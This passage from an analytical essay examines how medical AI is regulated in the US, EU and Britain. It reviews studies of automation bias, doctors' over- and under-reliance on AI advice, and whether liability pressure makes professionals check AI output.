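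Many doctors reject licensing AI. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, proposed that the AMA draft model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians as prescribers or managers of care, and to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The resolution responded partly to a bill in Congress that would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and to Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. The AMA's existing policy, which Tyroch reprints, is that a qualified human should generally be able to override an AI in medical decisions. It defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Under this policy, AI could rarely work unsupervised, however well it performed. Doctors also have a stake in keeping these limits, since the software would compete with them.

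A more basic weakness of the comparison with licensing is that software can pass a difficult test and fail a simple one. A medical examination covers a small part of medicine, but examiners know from long experience that a person who can answer difficult questions about kidney disease can usually also do simpler things, such as notice that two records belong to different patients. A developer can also replace the model after the test, which has no close equivalent for a doctor. However, a regulator can test software on 100,000 old cases in a few days, far more than any candidate for a medical licence could complete.

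### Software outside the rules

All three claims assume that the sector has a standard for the software. American medicine often has no such standard. The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which Congress narrowed in 2016 to exclude some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To be excluded, the software must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, and they must not need to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images is not excluded, so an X-ray tool needs FDA review, but a program that suggests treatments from a patient's written notes may not.

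AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* described generative tools in November 2024 as largely unregulated unless they met the definition of a medical device, and said ChatGPT fell well outside that definition. The boundary is still uncertain. The FDA issued new guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but its later paper on generative AI does not explain which functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. Developers also want to keep the boundary, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to leave software that does not meet the statutory definition out of its new framework.

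Congress excluded this software from FDA review because a doctor can examine the reasons for its advice. If doctors usually accept the advice without examining the reasons, neither the FDA nor the doctor has checked it. So a hospital that points to such a tool's compliance with federal device law has shown very little about its safety.

Even the rules for devices may be incomplete. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that existing frameworks do not fully account for bias, invented output or "drift", in which a model's performance changes over time. Its letter supports measures proportionate to risk. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the manufacturers' group AdvaMed had earlier argued that the FDA's powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its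 review routes.

Supporters of sector standards can reply that these are reasons to improve the sector's rules, not to write a general law for AI. For example, Congress could extend FDA review to software whose advice doctors rarely question. This is reasonable, but it implies that present standards are not enough.

### Errors that readers share

Sector rules also rely on assumptions about how people make mistakes. In British breast screening, for example, two readers normally examine each mammogram because one may notice a cancer that the other missed. This benefit depends on the two readers missing different cancers.

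Suppose two readers each miss 5% of tumours, and their mistakes are independent. Both would miss the same tumour 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 times in 10,000. Now suppose both follow the same AI model, which also misses 5%. Both would then miss every tumour the model misses, or 500 in 10,000. Each reader is as accurate as before, and the hospital still complies with a rule requiring two readers, but the second reader no longer catches any tumours that the first misses.

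Real readers will fall somewhere between these extremes. If each misses a share *p* of tumours, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples that share, from 0.25% to about 0.73%. Two readers' mistakes are not fully independent even without AI, because a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. The useful comparison is therefore between the correlation with the tool and the correlation without it.

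A tool that is more accurate than either of two readers can still cause the pair to miss more tumours. If each reader misses 5% of tumours and the tool misses 1%, two independent readers in one hospital would together miss 25 tumours in 10,000, but they would miss 100 if they always followed the tool. In a hospital with only one reader, the same tool would reduce the misses from 500 to 100. In both hospitals, the tool would meet a standard that compares it with an individual clinician, even though it would increase the misses in the hospital with two readers.

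Finance has a similar problem. A borrower can try another bank if one loan officer wrongly rejects her. But if all the banks use the same credit model, they will probably all reject her, even if each bank has met its regulator's standard.

This is a good argument against the simplest version of the first claim. A rule can treat people and software equally and still fail to address a risk that arises because many people use the same software. It doesn't follow that every AI system needs extra duties. A regulator could instead test how the whole arrangement performs, or require one reader to work without the tool.

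### What the FDA is considering

The FDA has begun to ask whether its standards suit generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. By early November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Traditional testing runs software on a representative sample of inputs and checks its outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA as accepting that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two generative AI products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft preliminary X-ray findings for a radiologist to review. In 2026, both received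 the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. A radiologist who edits a finished draft may be closer to accepting a default than one who considers a spot that software has highlighted.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains how the agency might assess risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. It may give information, direct a person's action, act under a professional's supervision, or act alone. The second is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. More autonomy means less oversight and so a greater chance of harm. This ordering is sensible, but how much riskier "fully autonomous" software is than "supervised" software depends on how many errors the supervisor catches. If automation bias is severe, the two categories may carry almost the same risk.

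The agency's most novel idea is a "competency-based approach" that borrows from medical training and licensing. A developer would first test the device on standard sets of questions and cases, then confirm the results in clinical conditions, perhaps by using old patient records or by running the software alongside normal care without letting it affect treatment. This resembles the third claim, since the developer would have to show that the device is competent before patients depended on it.

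The FDA has not decided whose competence an AI device should match. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency suggests either a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. Suppose the median radiologist finds 90 of 100 tumours and a panel finds 97. A tool that finds 93 would meet the median standard but not the panel standard. The median is a fair comparison where patients would otherwise see an ordinary radiologist, and the panel is fairer where a second doctor already checks the work. Neither comparison measures how radiologists perform when they use the tool.

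The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get useful tools sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Combining this with a safe harbour would be hard to justify, because the developer would gain protection before anyone knew how well its device worked. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

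Many details are missing. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how those levels relate to its existing device classes. Lawyers disagree about whether the agency would need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation, while Lenz thinks the premarket testing ideas fit existing procedures and only the monitoring ideas may not. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is formal guidance, which Covington warns could take months or years.

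### The EU's general law and Britain's regulators

The EU decided that sector standards were not enough, and its AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds general rules for AI to those of each sector. It bans a few practices and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that score borrowers, price life and health insurance or sort emergency patients by urgency. They also include AI in products that need independent assessment under existing safety law, as most diagnostic software does.

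Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and, under Article 14, design for human oversight. Organisations that deploy these systems must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. A breach can lead to a fine, but the Act does not itself provide compensation for people injured by a system.

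In July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
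| High-risk AI in products under sector safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Because of the delay, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a new diagnostic tool until about 20 months after the new product liability rules start to apply. During that gap, a patient who wants to show that the tool broke a safety rule will have to rely on medical device law.

The Act also makes some allowance for sector regulation. A device maker can combine the Act's tests and paperwork with those that medical device law already requires. A bank can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties by following financial rules on internal governance. Cars stay mainly under vehicle safety law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed similar treatment for medical devices, after manufacturers complained about duplication. The EU therefore accepts part of the first claim, but it still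 sets a common minimum for high-risk uses in sectors whose own rules barely cover AI.

In Britain, by contrast, a 2023 government white paper left existing regulators to apply five principles within their own sectors, and created no general AI regulator. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, relies mainly on its existing rules, including the senior managers regime.

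Relying on sector standards can produce rules that fit the task. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The regulator required named solicitors to remain accountable for the firm's work. The system needs the client's approval before it takes a step, and it cannot propose case law, an area where AI is known to invent citations. A general AI statute probably wouldn't contain such a specific restriction.

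Sector standards can be a weak safeguard when a law firm, a bank and a hospital all use the same general-purpose model. Each regulator can question the organisation it authorises, but may have little power over the model's developer. If a fault in the model affects all three organisations, each regulator may see only a few unexplained mistakes in its own sector.

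## How often people follow a machine that is wrong

If the developer and the regulators miss a fault in a shared model, the professional using it may be the last person who can stop the fault from harming someone. Many liability rules depend on that person to do so. The American medical boards' policy, the exemption of some decision-support software from FDA review and the proposed RISE Act all assume that a professional can usually catch the machine's errors.

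A negligence claim against a doctor who accepts dangerous advice from a diagnostic tool may fail if most doctors would have accepted it too. Suppose a tool gives such advice about 100 patients. A doctor who accepts it has done worse than most colleagues if doctors reject it for 90 of those patients, but has done what most of the profession would do if they reject it for only 30.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

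Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. In an experiment published in 1998, they and two colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator whose automated systems sometimes failed. One display falsely indicated an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. A doctor who testifies that the scan itself seemed to support the software's result may therefore be honest but mistaken.

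A year later, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without an aid. Missing such an event is an error of omission. The students with the aid also made errors of commission, following about two-thirds of its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

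In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published an influential review that attributed both kinds of error to how people allocate attention. People have limited attention and tend to shift it away from whatever the machine seems to handle well. This is often sensible, because a pilot who rechecked every instrument would have no time to fly. But it can also lead people to look at the right information without taking it in. The radiologist in the missed-tumour case could have looked straight at the tumour without noticing it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts as well as novices were susceptible.

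Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people show automation bias even when they have only one task to do, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. A lawyer can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, but a radiologist who doubts an all-clear has to read the whole film again.

### Counting the errors

Someone who follows wrong advice is not necessarily showing automation bias, because they might have made the same mistake alone. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* by having each participant make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same opinion.

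The over-reliance rate is how often a person who was right alone switches to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong. Suppose a professional decides 1,000 cases and gets 850 right without help. An AI system gives the right answer in 120 of the 150 cases the professional got wrong, and the wrong answer in 50 of the 850 the professional got right. The professional then responds as follows.

| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Cases |
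|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right answer | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the wrong answer | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the right answer | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer | 48 |

The over-reliance rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Accuracy still improves from 85% to 90.2%, because the professional now gets 850 + 72 − 20 = 902 cases right. But 20 people suffer from errors the professional would not have made alone, and a hospital that measured only overall accuracy might never learn about these errors.

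The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The same 20 errors are 40% of the cases in which the professional could have resisted bad advice, but only 2% of all cases. A hospital can use the lower figure to estimate how many claims it may face, but the higher one is more useful to a court or legislator deciding whether the professional is a reliable check, because it measures how often the professional fails when a check is needed.

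Ordinary work rarely produces the information needed to calculate either figure. If a radiologist sees the software's result before forming a view, there is no record of what she would have decided alone. A patient who sues the developer over a missed tumour must prove that the tool's error made a difference. Without that record, he cannot show whether he is one of the 20 whom the tool harmed or one of those whose tumour the radiologist would have missed anyway.

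### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how doctors respond to wrong advice from a chatbot. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

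The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group saw the chatbot's six recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of them. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

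Doctors who saw the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points. The main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores. With only 22 doctors in a group, one group may be better at diagnosis by chance. If the doctors who received the bad advice would otherwise have scored about two points higher than the rest, the raw difference would understate the harm by about two points, and adjusting for ability would correct this.

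Both figures probably understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because they are averages over all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw difference in the cases with errors was about 23 points. The averages also include doctors who did not look at the advice. Consulting it was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did.

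The score covered both a doctor's reasoning and the final diagnosis, but the diagnosis carried by far the most weight. According to MedPath, the best answer earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and each correct supporting finding earned one. Under an earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), the best answer would have earned only two points. The heavier weighting makes the total more sensitive to whether a doctor adopted the chatbot's wrong diagnosis. However, the doctors' accuracy on the top diagnosis alone shows a similar pattern, at 90.5% in one group and 76.1% in the other.

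The training is perhaps the most important detail for liability. These doctors had probably learned more about AI's weaknesses than most of their colleagues, and they were free to ignore the chatbot, so a regulator could hardly say that they lacked the knowledge or authority to reject its advice. Still, the trial was small and used written cases, so the doctors could not examine a patient or order a test, and they knew that nobody would be hurt. The advice was also wrong half the time, which is unusual and could have made some of them more suspicious than they would be of a tool that seldom fails.

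GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer models probably make fewer diagnostic errors, but the researchers planted the errors in this trial, so it tested the doctors more than the model. It is harder to know whether the doctors would have done any better if the wrong advice had come from another source.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors make diagnoses, object that any wrong information lowers accuracy. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter or an outdated textbook will also do worse than one who reads a correct version. On this view, the trial shows that bad advice makes diagnosis less accurate, but not that doctors trust it more because a machine produced it.

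The study doesn't settle this question. Both groups could consult ChatGPT, so the researchers did not compare them with doctors who had no AI, or with doctors who received the same errors from a person. To settle it, a trial would tell some doctors that their recommendations came from an AI system and others that the same recommendations came from a specialist. Half the doctors in each group would receive correct advice and half would receive the planted errors, making four groups. A fifth group would work without advice.

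Suppose wrong advice lowered doctors' scores from 85% to 73% when they thought it came from AI, but only to 79% when they thought it came from a specialist. The AI label would then account for 6 of the 12 points lost. If scores fell by 12 points under both labels, the doctors would be no more prone to follow wrong advice from AI than from a specialist. Comparing these scores with those of the fifth group, which worked alone, would show how much worse doctors did with either kind of bad advice than with no advice.

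The answer would affect some arguments about liability more than others. Those who think the professional should be liable compare AI to a colleague or a guideline, and that comparison would be stronger if wrong advice from each caused equal losses. But the patient is just as badly off whatever the source of the wrong advice. A hospital's software may also give an opinion on every scan, whereas radiologists ask a specialist about only a few, so the software would have many more opportunities to mislead them even if they trusted both equally.

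In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues asked American clinicians to diagnose hypothetical patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that their accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. The researchers warned that clinicians may be unable to safeguard against flawed AI.

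*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice likewise made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure probably refers to odds, since someone who is right half the time cannot become ten times as likely to be right. Multiplying even odds by ten would raise accuracy from 50% to about 91%, which is still a large benefit.

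In a Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with software that played difficult patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, which the doctor could see in 140 consultations but not in the other 120.

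The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of these (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake. Automation bias probably doesn't explain all of these matches, because doctors also made a matching mistake in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where the wrong suggestion was hidden. Some cases probably led the doctor and the software to the same mistake independently. The assistant also received only the answers to the doctor's questions, so a doctor who pursued a wrong diagnosis could have steered the software toward it too.

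The adjusted difference between 57% and 40% is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +37, so seeing a wrong suggestion may have had a large effect or none. The same assistant increased the share of consultations in which doctors had the correct diagnosis in their top three from 65% to 75%, a gain of 12.3 points after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the graders did not know which doctors had seen its suggestions.

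Cusacovich and colleagues also divided the cases by difficulty. The assistant improved accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter but reduced it by about 8 in the easiest, which fits the idea that AI creates new errors mainly where the professional would have been right alone. But the researchers defined an easy case as one that doctors without the assistant got right. Some of those doctors would have been right by luck, and other doctors would then do worse on the same cases with or without AI.

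### Mammograms and brain scans

The most cited experiment in radiology also shows a much larger effect. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

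*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

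The study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but did not record what each radiologist would have concluded alone, so these figures are not over-reliance rates. A wrong rating is also not always dangerous, since two neighbouring categories may differ only in how soon the patient should return. The results would still help a defendant radiologist, because a patient would struggle to persuade a court that no responsible colleague would have made the same mistake if most very experienced radiologists made similar ones in an experiment. The results would also help the patient in a claim against a hospital that relied on radiologists to catch the software's errors.

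Experience appeared to give more protection against wrong AI advice in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026). In the study, 20 radiology residents in Turkey read written reports of 15 fictional breast cases. Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their last two years, all of whom had completed a period of training in breast radiology, chose correctly in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

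The senior residents noticed that something was wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, while the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3. But these residents read written descriptions of mammograms rather than the images. A reader who knows what an irregular mass with blurred edges implies can see from the description that a low risk estimate makes no sense, whereas someone reading a mammogram must find the mass first. This may explain why Dratsch's radiologists, who read the images themselves, were much worse at resisting wrong advice.

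False alarms have a different effect from false reassurance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists check 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that may burst. Each radiologist read every scan with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the tool had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

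Without the tool, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm at 19 of 30 such spots. With it, they were certain at only seven, and their recommendations for a further MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain at 19 of 30 with and without it. However, the inexperienced readers also found 100% of real aneurysms with the tool, up from 69% without it. A hospital might reasonably accept some unnecessary scans in return, although an anxious patient might disagree.

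People sometimes follow a false alarm without believing it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. In an experiment that measured only their decisions, this would look like automation bias, even though they would be protecting themselves against a lawsuit.

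A change of mind after seeing AI advice can also result from careful work. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a mammogram's rating. Some had overlooked something that the AI highlighted, while others trusted the AI more than their own first impression, and neither reason was clearly more common. When residents changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. A resident who simply feels reassured has probably stopped checking, and so misses the chance to reject the advice after a second look.

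### Time pressure and experience

The 2026 pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues is useful because it recorded what people decided alone. In it, 28 pathology staff, mostly pathologists with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

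Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. For one common method, the threshold is 25%. If a pathologist wrongly judges a sample to be above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may receive the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

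The pathologists made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of them, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold that matters for testing. They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times. The switches resulted in nine fewer correct decisions overall, even though the average distance between the pathologists' estimates and the truth fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

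Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of 560 estimates, and compare it with a range of 6% to 11% in an earlier review of several medical fields. But the AI was not wrong in all 560, so the rate at which pathologists gave up a correct estimate when the AI was wrong must be higher. If, for example, the pathologist had been right and the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 120 estimates, the rate would be 38 ÷ 120, or about 32%. Some of the 38 may also be chance, because a pathologist who estimates 23% one week could easily estimate 27% two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

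The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Its model treats the final estimate as a mixture of the person's own estimate and the AI's:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

*F* is the final estimate, *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *w* is the weight the person gives to the AI's estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 15%, the AI estimates 45% and *w* is 0.5, the final estimate is 30%. Moving only halfway towards the AI's estimate feels like independent judgment, but it still takes the pathologist across the 25% line. In the fitted model, the pathologists gave their own estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44.

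Wrong switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. But the average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. The pathologists also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). These results give some support to holding hospitals responsible for the workloads they set, but it is limited because a countdown on each image is not the same as a long list of cases at the end of a shift.

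More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The questionnaire had four bands of experience, from less than five years to more than 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 on the same scale with each step up, a difference of about 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands. That difference is noticeable but too small to justify a rule that treats any senior professional as a dependable check. Experience is also a disadvantage if it makes people reject correct advice.

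### When people ignore good advice

Rosbach and colleagues describe the pathologists in their study as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the advice was correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. Several experiments suggest that such aversion, or something like it, is common.

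In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz reported an experiment in which about 180 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray.

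Doctors can also make too little use of a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 50 American physicians either a language model plus the usual resources or the usual resources alone. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, but the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual resources. That comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers wrote its prompts carefully, while the doctors given access used it as they liked. Rodman, a critic of the Pakistani trial, co-authored this study.

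Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found similar evidence outside medicine in a 2020 study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score, but a technical fault had made it display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong. They could not see the correct score, but they had other information about the families and used it. They also went against some correct scores, which is under-reliance if the software had judged the risk better than they did.

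The hotline study is especially valuable because the decisions and the errors were real. It also suggests why results differ so much. The hotline staff knew things about a family that the software did not, while Dratsch's radiologists judged the same image as the software. A professional with separate information is more likely to recognise a bad recommendation. This may be true of a loan officer who has met the borrower, or a lawyer who knows the client's history. But few controlled experiments have tested such people with current AI, so applying a percentage from radiology to banking or law is risky.

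The same person can also both over-rely and under-rely on AI. In the 1,000-case example, the professional accepted 40% of the wrong advice but also rejected 40% of the right advice (48 of 120 cases). The AI alone would have been right in 920 cases, 18 more than the professional was with its help. By rejecting advice, the professional protected 30 people from the AI's errors but left 48 with errors the AI would have corrected. If real professionals behave like this, a rule that requires them to make the final decision will reduce accuracy, even though it prevents some of the AI's mistakes.

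Telling the professional to be more sceptical would not necessarily help. Suppose they became half as likely to accept any advice that contradicted their first decision. They would switch to a wrong answer in 10 cases instead of 20, but accept only 36 corrections instead of 72. Right decisions would fall from 902 to 876. To do better, the professional has to become more sceptical of wrong advice without becoming equally sceptical of right advice.

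## Whether the threat of liability makes people check the machine

Supporters of professional liability expect doctors and lawyers to check the software more carefully if they may have to pay for an error. Psychologists tested a milder form of this idea long before modern AI by telling people they would have to justify their actions.

### Accountability in the laboratory

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on accountability. It used a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier study, which compared students with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the group's standard version of the task, in which students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map.

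The 2000 experiment varied what the students expected to answer for. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who had to justify nothing. Accountability for response speed or for tracking the target did not have the same benefit. People seem to put their effort into what they will be asked about. A radiologist who must account for missed tumours may therefore check the software more carefully, while one whose manager counts only films read per hour may not.

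The effect of accountability on professionals is less clear. In the 1998 cockpit experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Airline pilots probably feel accountable already, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this may be because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more, and imposing accountability by law may not make people conscientious.

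Accountability may matter most when the machine is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. People who use a medical AI tool that is right 98% of the time have far fewer errors to find and so get much less practice in finding them.

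Research on newer systems indirectly supports the idea that incentives matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may have arisen because participants had no reason to review the advice. However, experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of incentives from that of knowledge. Experts doing familiar work can also show the bias, as the German radiologists did when they so often misrated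 mammograms after a wrong AI suggestion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Liability is meant to overcome this by making uncorrected errors more expensive, but an organisation could also make corrections easier.

Legal liability is slower and less certain than the accountability in these experiments. The students knew they would have to explain themselves within the hour, but a doctor who accepts wrong advice may hear nothing about it for years, and most injured patients never sue. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation at Arizona State University, questions whether the older findings apply to current technology at all.

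### A test with a current AI system

Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in July 2026, comes closest to repeating the accountability experiment with modern AI. They recruited licensed physicians in China and analysed results from 96 of them, randomly divided into four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2, and could then revise the first answer. One group was told nothing about responsibility. The others read that the physician was fully responsible, that the physician and the AI's developers were equally responsible, or that responsibility was "dynamic", with reminders when the physician and the AI disagreed.

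| Statement about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Liu and Wu infer that liability pressure alone may not overcome automation bias. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because physicians who were given no such statement probably assumed they were responsible anyway, as doctors normally are, and nobody could be sued over an online exercise. The groups were also so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.9 percentage points to a gain of 9.8, so the study does not rule out a useful effect.

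The equal-responsibility group did worse than the group without a statement, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Physicians may have been less careful because they thought the developer shared the blame. If that happens in practice, it is a drawback of dividing liability between doctors and developers.

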